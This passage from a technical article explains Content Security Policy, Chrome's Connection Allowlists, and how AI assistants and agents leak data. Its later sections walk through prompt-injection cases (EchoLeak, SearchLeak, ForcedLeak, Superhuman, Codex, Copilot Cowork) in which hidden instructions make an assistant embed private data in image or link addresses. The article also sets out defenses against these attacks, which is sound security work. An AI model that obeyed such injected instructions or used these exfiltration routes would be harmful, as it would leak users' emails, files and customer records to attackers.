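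Scripts from other companies make the problem worse. A shop may use outside services for advertising, analytics and customer chat, and each can change its code without telling the shop. Some need `eval`, which is one reason 77% of policies in HTTP Archive's data allow it. Google had similar trouble when it introduced Trusted Types, because many open-source libraries broke the rules, Google engineer Jen Ozmen said in a 2024 talk. Google's engineers sent corrections to the libraries' owners, but some were still waiting for approval. In those cases Google kept its own corrected copies, which few companies have the resources to do.

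Weichselbaum warned that filing hundreds of requests for development teams to add a CSP would probably produce policies that attackers could bypass, because any policy would satisfy the request. Google instead gave its teams a ready-made module that sets a strict policy and adds nonces to scripts automatically. In Report URI's ten years of data, the protections that spread fastest and were well configured, such as encrypted connections, were mostly those that hosting companies and browsers could switch on for everyone. A strict CSP needs changes to each site's own pages, which a hosting company cannot easily make.

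A policy with nonces can be weak if the site reuses them. This can happen by accident when a site caches a page and sends the same copy, nonce included, to every visitor. A survey that looks for keywords in one response per page will still count the policy as a good one. The 2016 survey could not have detected reuse either, because it replaced every nonce with the same placeholder before comparing policies. Detecting reuse requires requesting a page more than once and checking whether the nonce changes.

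### Tightening a policy in report-only mode

Suppose the recipe site has an old, weak policy and wants to move to nonces. It can keep enforcing the old policy while it tests the new one in report-only mode:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://cdn.example.com
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: script-src 'nonce-k8Qz3vT1' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'; report-uri /csp-reports
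```

Visitors notice no change, and their browsers send reports about the new policy to `/csp-reports`. After a week, the developers might learn that the policy would disable the "print this recipe" button, which uses an inline event handler, and an old newsletter form in the footer. They move the button's code into an approved script, add the nonce to the form's script tag, and then read the next week's reports.

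Some reports will never stop, because browser extensions add their own scripts to the pages people visit. The code sample in a report helps developers recognize these reports. Once only they are left, the site can enforce the new policy and drop the old one.

Google works in much the same way on a larger scale. Weichselbaum described rolling out a change to a gradually rising share of traffic, with a quick way to reverse it. For Trusted Types, Ozmen advised collecting reports and rewriting code as many times as necessary before enforcing the rule. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* found that most of the Google products it checked also send a report-only policy alongside the enforced one, which shows the company what is loading on its pages. Google follows this method with a collection system it built itself, so the advice does not depend on Report URI, which sells report collection and has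 an obvious interest in recommending it.

In report-only mode, the reports cover only what visitors do, so a form that people use once a year may produce none until the policy is enforced and breaks it. A policy in this mode also blocks nothing, and a site can easily leave it there for years. In 2016 about 10% of distinct policies were report-only. Report URI found that the strict policy on Google's search homepage was still report-only, although Gmail and YouTube enforced theirs.

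### What reduced Google's XSS payouts

XSS accounted for 30% of the rewards that Google paid to outside researchers for reporting security bugs in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023, according to Google engineer Daniel Vogelheim, whom The Register quoted in December 2023. Report URI presents the drop as "CSP's scoreboard", arguing that CSP deserves credit for anything Trusted Types achieve because sites switch them on through a CSP header.

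That is true of the header, but it is weak evidence about the part of CSP that decides which scripts may run. Vogelheim was arguing for Trusted Types in a discussion of whether Mozilla should support them, and said that all of the XSS rewards in 2023 were for properties that had not yet moved to Trusted Types. Google had learned of no XSS in the previous three years on those that had, according to Vogelheim. Google had earlier examined the DOM-based XSS bugs that its automated code checks had missed, and estimated that Trusted Types could have prevented at least 61% of them. By October 2024, according to Ozmen, Google enforced Trusted Types on more than 400 applications and had received no reports of DOM-based XSS in any of them.

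Trusted Types cannot be the whole explanation either, because they do not cover text the server writes into the page. If applications with Trusted Types had no XSS of any kind, something else must have stopped server-side XSS.

Kern (2024) writes in *Secure by Design at Google* that Google has "all but eliminated" the risk of XSS in applications built on its main internal frameworks. Kern gives most of the credit to the tools Google's developers use, and the explanation does not mention CSP. Because training alone does not prevent XSS mistakes in a large application, Google's libraries give safe text a different type from ordinary text, much as Trusted Types do in the browser. If a developer passes ordinary text to a function that needs safe text, the program does not compile, so the mistake never reaches a user. This is a first line of defense, like escaping, and it leaves fewer injections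 for CSP to block.

Weichselbaum described the browser protections in the same frameworks, which power more than 300 public applications and enforce both a strict CSP and Trusted Types by default. Around 2020, Google's web applications had more than 100 XSS bugs a year. By 2024, Weichselbaum reported "almost no exploitable XSS" in the hundreds of applications built on these frameworks, and far fewer XSS bugs in older ones. Because a new application gets all of these protections at once, its record cannot show how much each contributed.

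Google's 2018 count of valid reports, however, included the 12 bugs that CSP had blocked, since the flaws were still in the code and had to be fixed. CSP can make a bug harmless without stopping researchers from finding and reporting it. Trusted Types and safer frameworks keep developers from creating the bug, so they are the more likely cause of a steep fall in reports. Google may have paid less for bugs that CSP had blocked, which would give CSP a larger part in the fall in payouts.

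The size of the fall is uncertain too. Report URI describes a drop of roughly 86% in Google's most expensive class of bug, but 30% and 4.1% are shares of total rewards. If Google paid more for other kinds of bugs in 2023 than in 2018, XSS's share would have fallen even if the amount paid for it had stayed the same.

Most websites have neither Google's frameworks nor its strict policies. In a talk description for an August 2025 conference, Google engineers wrote that XSS was still the dominant class of bugs that attackers exploit on the web (Google, 2025). They hoped that browsers would eventually turn on some of these protections by default.

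## Controlling where a web page may send data

CSP can also limit which servers a page contacts. These limits are meant to prevent exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it) after an injection has succeeded.

### How loading an image sends data

A browser requests each image on a page from a server, and the request includes the image's full address, which can contain almost any text after the host name. An attacker who chooses the address and runs the host can read that text. The server does not have to return a picture, so the visitor may see only a broken image or nothing at all. Requests for fonts, style sheets and videos can carry data in the same way.

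Three directives cover the most obvious routes out of a page:

- `img-src` lists the hosts that the page may load images from.
- `connect-src` lists the addresses that scripts may contact in the background, for example to save a draft.
- `form-action` lists the addresses that forms on the page may be sent to.

`img-src` and `connect-src` fall back to `default-src`, as `script-src` does, but `form-action` does not. A policy with only `default-src 'self'` therefore still lets a form send its contents anywhere.

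Which directive applies depends on how the browser sends the data. An outside researcher showed GitHub that `form-action` did not cover all of its forms. GitHub (2017) explained that some forms used a script to send their contents, so the browser instead applied `connect-src`, which allowed other companies' hosts. An attacker could have used such a form to send some of its contents to one of those hosts. GitHub considered the risk low, partly because the companies might ignore the unexpected data.

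### Do these rules help once a script runs?

Weichselbaum and colleagues gave these directives little credit because a running script can get around them. For example, it can send the visitor to a new page whose address contains the stolen data, which none of the three directives covers. It can also do harm without contacting another server, such as by changing the email address on the visitor's account, because the site treats the script's requests as the visitor's own.

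A list of permitted hosts still blocks the simplest scripts, such as one that copies card numbers from a shop's checkout page and posts them to a fixed address. This gives some protection against attackers who use the same code on thousands of shops, but much less against someone who has read the site's policy and chosen a route it allows.

These directives are easier to justify when an attacker can inject only markup. Even if a strict CSP blocks every injected script, the attacker's HTML stays on the page, and images and forms work without scripts. Weichselbaum and colleagues accepted that the other directives might stop some of these "scriptless" attacks, such as those that redirect a form to the attacker's server or use style rules to disguise the page and trick the visitor. But they thought this improved security only on a site whose policy already stopped scripts, since an attacker who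 can run a script does not need these weaker methods.

The two views are compatible, and together they suggest that a site should fix its script rules first and then restrict where data can go. Most sites have not reached the second step, because their script rules usually still allow any inline script.

### What GitHub restricted

GitHub (2016) described a policy that allowed scripts from only one host, which GitHub controlled. The company then hired the security firm Cure53 to find out what an attacker could still do after injecting content into its pages. Report URI notes that GitHub published the findings, most of which concerned attacks the policy could not stop.

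One of these attacks used images. Malformed markup can make a browser treat the page text that follows it as part of an image's address and send that text to the image's host. On GitHub, the text might have included a CSRF token, a secret value in a form that proves a request came from the site's own pages. An attacker with the token could try to forge a request in the visitor's name.

GitHub (2017) knew about this attack and deliberately shortened its `img-src` list. With a short list, the browser blocks requests to the attacker's host even if the injected image tag is on the page. Nonces would not have helped, because the attack uses no script. GitHub also observed that many sites have fairly permissive image rules, which is understandable for sites whose members post pictures hosted elsewhere.

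GitHub's 2016 policy still allowed inline styles, so it did little against an attacker who wanted to disguise a page.

### Why CSP leaves gaps

CSP sorts requests by type and has a directive for each, so whenever browsers gain a new way to contact a server, someone has to decide which directive covers it. Prefetching, in which the browser loads something before the visitor needs it, shows how this can go wrong. In 2018, Yoav Weiss reported in the bug tracker for WebKit, Safari's browser engine, that CSP would get a `prefetch-src` directive to block potential leaks through prefetching. WebKit's developers added the directive, but MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* now lists it as deprecated and non-standard and advises against using it.

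Other connections do not fit CSP's categories well. A page can ask the browser to look up a host's numeric address in advance (DNS prefetch). The lookup transfers no file, but it reveals the host's name, which can contain a little data. WebRTC, which websites use for video calls, connects browsers directly to each other. CSP has a directive for WebRTC, but no browser supports it, according to *Connection-Allowlist*, a guide from CentralCSP, a company that sells CSP monitoring.

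Whether these gaps count as flaws depends on what CSP is meant to do, which its designers had not settled. The agenda in W3C's *Web Application Security Working Group* (2024) included 15 minutes on the question "Should the threat model include exfiltration?" W3C (2025) lists a session at the following year's meeting that grew out of a discussion of attacks in the visitor's browser, where the mood was that "CSP was never built for this".

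### One list for every connection

Mike West, a Google engineer who co-edits the CSP standard, has proposed a separate mechanism for this purpose. West, in *Connection Allowlists*, argues that a leak through a font request is just as bad as one through an image or a script, so a defense against exfiltration should not distinguish between them. The site sends one list of permitted destinations, and the browser refuses every other connection that the page tries to open:

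```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://cdn.example.com/*" "https://api.example.com/v1/*")
```

`response-origin` stands for the address the page came from. The other entries are patterns in which `*` matches any text, so the last one permits everything under `/v1/` on that host. A second header, `Connection-Allowlist-Report-Only`, works like CSP's report-only mode.

Under West's draft, the browser skips any entry it cannot interpret, so a typing error in one entry makes the list stricter. Leaving out the parentheses is more serious, because the browser then applies no list. Developers used to CSP should also be careful with commas, because here the browser uses only the first list and ignores any that follow a comma.

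The browser checks the destination before it opens a connection. West (2026) explained that the browser applies CSP first and then the Connection Allowlist, and that either can block the request. The draft also adds checks deeper in the browser, where it looks up a host and where it obtains a connection, to catch features that do not make ordinary requests. A DNS lookup has no path to compare, so the browser allows it if any pattern on the allowlist could match that host.

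### Redirects and WebRTC

A server on the list can respond to a request by redirecting the browser to a server that is not on the list. If the original request contained private data, the first server can copy it into the new address. West's draft therefore blocked all redirects, though West doubted that this would suit real websites and set out several alternatives. The browser could check each new address against the list, as it does for CSP. Or developers could mark which entries may redirect, either anywhere or only to other destinations on the list.

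Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, chose a single redirect setting for the whole list, according to a note by Chromium developer Andrew Verge that Mozilla copied into its bug tracker. The browser refuses all redirects under `redirects=block`, the default, and permits them all under `redirects=allow`, wherever they lead.

Report URI's customer guide, *Connection Allowlist*, describes the default as blocking only redirects to destinations not on the list. Chromium's tests require the browser to refuse even a redirect from a site to itself, so the default probably blocks all redirects. An API that redirects requests from an old address to a new one would then stop working.

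Switching to `redirects=allow` greatly weakens the protection, because any forwarding page on a listed host can then be used to reach any other host. CSP checks the host a redirect leads to, although Report URI claimed in its announcement of the feature that a browser follows redirects from a host approved in `connect-src` to anywhere else. A site that has to allow redirects should therefore keep its CSP directives, which still apply to the types of request they cover.

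The Connection Allowlist also has a single setting for WebRTC, which it blocks unless the site adds `webrtc=allow`. Developers cannot list the addresses in advance because browsers in a video call discover each other's addresses as they connect, according to another of Verge's notes in Mozilla's tracker. Chrome enforces the rule both in the process that runs the page and in a separate process, in case an attacker has taken over the first.

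### What the list does not control

The list covers network connections and almost nothing else. Pages can also pass information through side channels, indirect signals such as how long an operation takes or what the browser has stored in its cache. West (2026) reasonably ruled these out of scope because a list of addresses is poorly suited to controlling them. For example, the browser has no address to check when one page measures how busy another is keeping the processor.

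The list also doesn't restrict messages between pages open in the same browser. Each list applies to one page, not to the whole site, so if a script on a restricted page can reach another page of the same site that has no list, it can send data from there. West's draft suggests sandboxing the restricted page so that the browser treats it as belonging to a different site.

Frames, which display one page inside another, create a similar gap because a page might pass data to a frame with a looser list or none. Maslen's *Intent to Prototype* describes a Microsoft plan to let a page require everything it embeds to follow a list. The browser would load an embedded page only if that page accepted the requirement, and the same limits would apply to any frames inside it. Microsoft has not given a release date.

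The list also cannot protect data sent to an approved destination where an attacker can read it, such as a file-sharing service with public uploads. Narrow patterns help if the attacker's files and the site's own are under different paths. CSP can restrict paths too, at least until a redirect, so Report URI overstates the difference when it calls this control over paths the main practical difference from CSP.

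### From design review to Chrome 152

West (2025) put the idea on the agenda of W3C's web security group in October 2025 and, on November 25, asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, to examine the design. Toreini (2026) replied for the Technical Architecture Group on February 9, calling the proposal "generally sensible" but asking what other browser makers thought of it and whether average developers wanted it.

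West answered that neither Apple nor Mozilla had formally responded. Most current demand came from developers who wanted to isolate untrusted content generated by AI agents, and Microsoft and Google were interested in that use. This only partly answered the question about average developers, though West added that a fairly broad range of them had previously wanted protection from card-skimming scripts.

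In March, Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) described plans for a trial in which registered sites could use the header with real visitors. The first version covered page resources such as images, as well as navigation, redirects and prefetching. Coverage of WebRTC and WebSocket was to follow during the trial. In April, Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced that the trial would run from Chrome 148 to Chrome 151 and advised sites to keep their existing protections in the meantime.

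On June 9, West (2026) reported that feedback was "relatively positive" and consisted mainly of requests for more features. West did not say how many sites had taken part or whether the list had stopped any attacks. The architecture group closed its review as completed on July 9, according to Lafon (2026). On August 25, Chrome for Developers (2026) announced that Connection Allowlists were shipping in Chrome 152. Report URI's *Newsletter* (2026) confirmed that the release covered desktop computers, Android and WebView, which Android apps use to display web pages.

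Firefox and Safari have not shipped Connection Allowlists. Chromium recorded "No signal" from either in March, and CentralCSP's *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser* reported the same shortly before the Chrome release. Report URI expects other browsers to add support "soon" but cites no commitment from their makers. Mozilla's bug tracker contains Chromium's tests for the feature, but Mozilla imports such tests routinely, and Firefox fails many of them. Browsers without support ignore the header, so for their users only the site's CSP limits where a page may send data.

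### One account page under both policies

Suppose the recipe site has an account page that shows a member's name, email address and private notes. The page uses an API on a separate host and displays photos that members have linked from all over the web. Its CSP has strict script rules and some limits on outgoing data:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k8Qz3vT1' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'; connect-src 'self' https://api.example.com; img-src https:; form-action 'self'
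```

The developers consider replacing the last three directives with the Connection Allowlist shown earlier, which permits the site itself, `cdn.example.com` and the `/v1/` part of the API. The table compares what the directives and the allowlist would each do if a trusted script turned out to be malicious. "Unlisted" means a host that appears in neither header.

| What the script tries | The CSP | The Connection Allowlist in Chrome 152 |
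|---|---|---|
| Contact an unlisted host in the background | Blocked by `connect-src` | Blocked |
| Send a form to an unlisted host | Blocked by `form-action` | Blocked |
| Load an image from an unlisted host | Allowed over HTTPS | Blocked |
| Load a font from an unlisted host | Allowed, as no directive covers fonts | Blocked |
| Load another script from an unlisted host | Allowed by `'strict-dynamic'` | Blocked |
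| Send the visitor to a page on an unlisted host | Allowed | Blocked |
| Open a WebRTC connection | Allowed | Blocked |
| Contact the API outside `/v1/` | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pass data to another page of the site that has no list | Allowed | Allowed |

The developers could tighten the CSP by adding a rule for fonts, shortening the list for images, specifying the API's path and sending a second policy that lists hosts for scripts, but the rows for navigation and WebRTC would stay the same.

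The Connection Allowlist blocks more of the page's legitimate traffic too. Members' photos would disappear unless the site copied them to its own host. Signing in through another company could also fail, and two days after the release, Chrome for Developers advised sites in *FedCM* (2026) to add their sign-in provider to the list. Chromium's tests also require the browser to block ordinary links to unlisted sites. The developers could use the list on the account page and leave it off recipe pages, which are full of links to other people's blogs, but a malicious script on the account page might then be able to send the member's notes out through a recipe page.

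## Blocking images and links in an AI assistant's answers

An AI assistant can leak data through the same kind of image request as a web page. On a web page, the attacker has to find a place where the site fails to escape outside text, but a chat window can leak data without that flaw. Injected instructions can make the assistant write the image into its answer, and the window displays it as usual.

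### How a displayed answer sends data

Many assistants format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML, and if the answer contains an image, the browser requests it from the host in the image's URL.

Microsoft (2025) describes an attack in which hidden instructions in an email or document lead the assistant to look up some of the user's data and write an image address that contains the data and points to the attacker's server. The image loads as soon as the answer appears, which sends the data to that server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user only has to ask the assistant an ordinary question, without clicking anything. A link can send data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

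The chat window could prevent both by escaping the whole answer and showing it as plain text. Escaping works here because a browser, not a model, interprets the answer. But users would lose formatting, pictures and clickable sources, so vendors look for narrower restrictions.

Microsoft calls such barriers deterministic because they stop a particular attack whatever the model does, and prefers them to detectors that catch only most injected text. But each barrier stops only the attacks its rule covers, and attackers look for ones it doesn't cover.

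### The barriers, from the answer to the browser

Before an answer reaches the chat window, a filter can remove links and images from it. Google lists such a filter among the defenses of its Gemini assistant. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses and removes addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as malicious. Blocking outside images is a much stronger defense, because Safe Browsing cannot flag an address that an attacker has just set up. The security company Checkmarx quoted Google as writing that this rule makes the best-known image attack "not applicable to Gemini".

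The rule does not protect Google's other products. In November 2025 a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's programming tool, could leak data through Markdown images. Google classified the report as intended behavior, according to Willison, but it also listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

Users often need some links, so a filter can keep addresses on approved hosts and remove the rest. Glean, which sells an AI assistant for workplaces, also checks where each address came from. Its filter keeps an address if the user supplied it, a trusted tool returned it, or it is on a trusted domain. An address that appears nowhere in the conversation or the tools' output counts as fabricated. This is a sensible test for data theft, because the model has usually just composed any address that contains private data.

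The provider can also fetch images through its own server, so that the user's browser never contacts an outside host. This hides the user's IP address but does not by itself stop data from leaking, because the server has to request the same image URL, and the outside host receives any data that URL contains. The server therefore needs a rule for which URLs to refuse.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the host, as it explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's index of the web shows that it was already public, according to Gend's *AI agent link safety*. If loading an address would send out information from the conversation, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

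The chat page's CSP applies last. Its `img-src` list can block an image that the filter missed, but it doesn't affect links that the user clicks.

### EchoLeak and a service that relayed requests

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from those files by sending an employee a single email, and named the attack EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed how the attack got past Copilot's defenses.

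A detector for injected instructions missed the email because it read like normal business correspondence. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The CSP then blocked images from the attacker's host, so if only the detector and the filter had failed, the attacker would still have needed the employee to click a link.

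The CSP failed because it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses to prepare previews. The browser sent a request containing the stolen data to this service, which passed it on to the attacker's server. The CSP would have blocked a redirect to that server, but it applies only to requests the browser makes, and a Microsoft server made the second request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and customers did not have to do anything. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. The only known thefts using EchoLeak were Aim Labs' own demonstrations, and Willison's list of similar demonstrations starts in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too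 far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a product in use.

In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it responds to such reports by protecting against the whole class of attack, including variants. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a variant that still worked in Copilot's enterprise search. The CSP again blocked unknown hosts but allowed Bing, whose image search fetches images from addresses that users supply.

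Copilot also had a step that turned image tags into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so it had already sent the image request by then. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack needed one click, on a prepared link to a genuine Microsoft site. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web, and has patched it. Varonis recommends sanitizing an answer as the browser displays it and checking the list of permitted hosts for any service that fetches URLs on request.

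### ForcedLeak and an expired domain

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents that work with customer records. Some of these records come from sales inquiries that anyone can submit through a public web form. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported that hidden instructions in an inquiry could make an agent leak other people's details when an employee asked about the inquiry.

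Salesforce's CSP allowed images only from listed hosts. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma registered the domain and received the leaked data there. The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it, but it became dangerous without any change to the policy.

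Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its CSP. From September 8, 2025, it also required an administrator to approve every outside address that an agent generates or calls, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported. In its alert, Salesforce called this "a crucial defense-in-depth control" for use after a successful injection. The company declined to say whether anyone had abused the flaw, according to a Register article republished by Update Gamers (2025).

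PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how the new rule works in Agentforce's chat. Before the browser displays an answer, a filter replaces every address not on the trusted list with a placeholder. The filter covers HTML and CSS as well as Markdown, so it also catches frames and background images. PromptArmor notes that it does not restrict the agent's tools, which need other limits, such as human approval.

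The protection now depends on what administrators add to the list. They can use wildcards, and each entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce installation, not only to its agents. Salesforce lets them set CSP directives for each entry, and PromptArmor advises them to allow images only from hosts meant to supply images. It also warns against wildcards that cover sites where outsiders can post material. This warning is relevant because the sample entry in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* is the address of Google Docs, a host that had already caused trouble for another company.

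### Superhuman and a host that kept what it received

That company was Superhuman, which makes an email program with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, describes how one email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak many others. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail and did not need to open the malicious message.

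Superhuman's CSP blocked images from unknown hosts, including the attacker's. But it allowed the Google host that serves Google Docs, which also serves Google Forms, a survey tool that can record data sent in a request. When the browser requested an image from that host, a form stored the contents of the request, and the attacker read them as survey responses. In PromptArmor's tests, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Superhuman Go, a sister product that connects to services such as Gmail and Stripe, loaded images directly from the attacker's domain.

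PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. It released more fixes in December and January as it extended the work to other products and PromptArmor reported further problems. PromptArmor mentions no thefts apart from its own tests. It also does not detail the fixes, so Superhuman may have stopped displaying outside images or may only have removed one host from its list.

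The same kind of host caused a leak at OpenAI a few months later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that the Codex agent could send a user's emails to a Google form by displaying an image. PromptArmor told OpenAI in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed the problem. OpenAI had published its rule for ChatGPT by that April, but the rule evidently did not protect Codex.

### Copilot Cowork and messages to the user's own inbox

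Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out tasks across a user's email, files and Teams messages. It asks for approval before it messages anyone other than the user, which stops a misled agent from mailing files to a stranger. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) found that Cowork skips this step when the recipient is the user. The exception looks harmless because users can already see everything the agent sends them.

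But Outlook and Teams load outside images in messages. A misled agent could put the image in a message instead of an answer, and the request went out when the user opened the message. PromptArmor used this to leak download links that let anyone fetch the user's files without signing in. The attack succeeded in all five trials and also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two models Cowork was using. Five trials are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that the model could not be relied on to refuse.

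PromptArmor presents the problem as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug. It does not report any thefts outside its tests or any fix by Microsoft. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits when customers worry about them. However, Microsoft does promise in its documentation that sending messages requires approval, and does not mention this exception there.

Administrators can reduce the damage by blocking downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service. This would make the leaked links useless, but employees could open the protected files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. Messages would still load outside images, so data could still leak through them.

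### Why a trusted name is not enough

Each vendor had trusted a destination that looked safe. Microsoft owned Teams, the expired domain had a connection to Salesforce, Google Docs is a reputable service, and the user's own inbox seemed the safest recipient. None of this determined whether an outsider could obtain the data. A host is safe for images only if it does not forward requests, no outsider can read what it receives, and its owner keeps control of the domain. Whether a host meets these conditions is hard to check if it runs dozens of services, and can change at any time.

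The danger of an approved image host lies in what it does with the request, rather than in the files it serves, as with scripts. A developer who checks only the host's pictures will miss this danger. CSP also has no nonces for images. Even if it did, the chat window would still need a way to decide which of the assistant's images should get one, and the filter already makes that decision.

### Repairs that close the route and repairs that shorten the list

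Some fixes instead keep the attacker's text from reaching the assistant. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to hide outside email from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a test described in *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), a message from Google stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it or use it in an answer.

| Repair | Effect on the image route | What remains possible |
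|---|---|---|
| Gemini displays no outside images | Closes it in answers | Leaks through links that a user clicks |
| Agentforce removes all addresses that are not on its trusted list | Closes it except to trusted hosts | Leaks through a badly chosen trusted host or through tools |
| Salesforce recovered the expired domain and corrected its CSP | Removes the unsafe entry | Leaks through any other unsafe host on the list |
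| Administrators block SharePoint downloads | None, but stolen file links stop working | Leaks of other data through images in messages |
| Administrators hide outside email from Copilot | None, but instructions in such email no longer reach the model | Injection through web pages and shared files |

Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak is harder to classify, because the published accounts do not specify whether the company stopped the Teams service from relaying requests or removed it from the list of permitted services. The repair did not stop all such relaying, since SearchLeak shows that at least one other permitted service could still relay requests a year later.

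Refusing all outside images is the most reliable of these measures, and an assistant whose answers are mostly text loses little by it. A product that has to show outside images can avoid a long list of allowed hosts by copying the images to its own host before the assistant reads anything private. The browser then doesn't need to contact any other host when an attacker's instructions take effect.

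### The support assistant's chat window

Suppose employees at the company with the support inbox read the assistant's summaries in a chat window. One of them asks for today's complaints, and the assistant reads the message about the late parcel, including the hidden request for other customers' details. The company wants the window to show no outside content except customers' photos of damaged goods and links to the courier's tracking pages.

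When an email arrives, ordinary software copies any attached photos to a host that the company controls. The chat page can then have a short policy:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'nonce-k8Qz3vT1'; style-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'; img-src https://photos.example.com; base-uri 'none'; form-action 'none'
```

The policy also blocks all frames and fonts. The photo host should only return stored pictures to employees. If a developer added a preview service to it that fetched outside addresses, the company would have the same weakness as Microsoft. The company also has to keep the domain registered.

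The model supplies only an order number for each tracking link. The harness looks up the order and writes the link, and a filter removes every other address before the browser displays any part of the answer. A misled assistant could still show the wrong customer's tracking link, but it could not put a list of customers into the address.

If the hidden request makes the assistant write an image address containing customers' details, the filter should remove the address. If the filter misses it, the CSP stops the browser from loading the image. An ordinary link that the filter misses is a bigger problem, because the CSP does not stop an employee from clicking it. A Connection Allowlist would also block the link from opening, for employees who use Chrome 152 or later.

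None of these rules applies to the assistant's emails, because other programs display them. The company can send those emails, including the daily digest to the support team, as plain text so that they contain no images to load. A reply could still reveal customers' details in its text. Hiding outside email from the assistant, as Copilot's administrators can, would stop the attack, but the assistant could then no longer reply to that email.

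The assistant also opens web pages to check on deliveries. Those requests come from the company's server, not an employee's browser, so neither the filter on its answers nor the chat page's CSP can stop them.

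## Restricting which web addresses an agent may fetch

An agent usually opens web pages through a fetch tool, which takes an address, requests the page and returns its text to the model. The agent can also use this tool to send data to a server by putting the data in the address it requests. A builder could easily overlook this risk because the tool seems only to read.

### How a request for a page carries data

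A misled agent can add private data to an address on the attacker's server and then fetch it, much as it can leak data through an image address in a chat window. Websites commonly log requested addresses, as OpenAI points out, so the attacker can read the data there. A fetch tool makes the request from a server in the background, rather than from the user's browser as with an image, and the user may see nothing.

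The fetch tool also brings in untrusted text, so it supplies two of the three elements in Willison's trifecta. An agent with this tool and access to private data has all three.

### Anthropic's rule for web fetch

In September 2025 Anthropic added a fetch tool to the Claude API, the service through which developers use its models in their own software. Willison (2025) quoted the documentation, which recommended the tool only for trusted environments or data that is not sensitive. It also set a rule that Claude may not construct addresses. The harness accepts an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

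- a message from the user;
- a result from a tool that the developer's own software runs;
- a result from an earlier web search or web fetch.

When the model requests a page, the harness checks whether the address appears in this material and blocks the request if it does not. Adding a customer's phone number to an address changes the address, so it no longer matches. The harness also rejects addresses that come from code the model has run on Anthropic's servers, since the model could have used the code to compose them.

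Like a nonce in CSP, the ban on fetching addresses composed by the model depends on where something came from, not on the reputation of a host. Willison had hoped for a stricter version that accepted only addresses the user had typed. Many applications paste outside text, such as an email to summarize, into the user's message, and any link in that text then counts as the user's. Links in results from a developer's tools can count as the user's too. But an attacker has to write such a link before the agent has looked anything up, so the link cannot contain what the agent finds later. Willison judged that the ban gave the most protection against common attacks.

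Developers can list permitted domains in the `allowed_domains` setting. Willison called this a much stronger mechanism, provided that nobody can use the listed domains to collect stolen data, which is hard to ensure. The default list for the browser agent in Google's Antigravity, for example, included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

### Why the check belongs in ordinary code

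The harness's comparison is more reliable than an instruction telling the model never to put private data in an address, because a persuasive email cannot change the comparison's result. The model would usually follow the instruction, but such an email might override it.

Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers keep looking for the remaining 1%. Checking each address against a fixed rule gives the same result every time, but attackers can still exploit any gap in the rule.

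### The 2026 repair

Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found that Claude's chat could leak information through its choice of which permitted links to follow. Anthropic, which said it had already identified the problem internally, fixed it by stopping the fetch tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. The tool could then fetch only addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned.

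The fix makes browsing less convenient. If a user asks Claude to read an article and then the report it links to, Claude has to find the report through a search or ask the user for the address.

Anthropic has since applied a different version of the rule to Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on developers' behalf. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, since October 7, 2026 these agents have been able to fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the session. Addresses in the user's messages and in search results count, but those in attached documents, the agent's standing instructions or the output of other tools do not. This excludes one of the sources of addresses that worried Willison in 2025.

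Links in pages the agent has already fetched do count, although Anthropic no longer counts them in Claude's chat. Anthropic may have kept them here because an agent doing research needs to follow links. Anthropic rightly claims only that the rule "reduces the risk" of data theft. Developers whose agents handle private data have good reason to add a domain list, which the service has supported since August 19.

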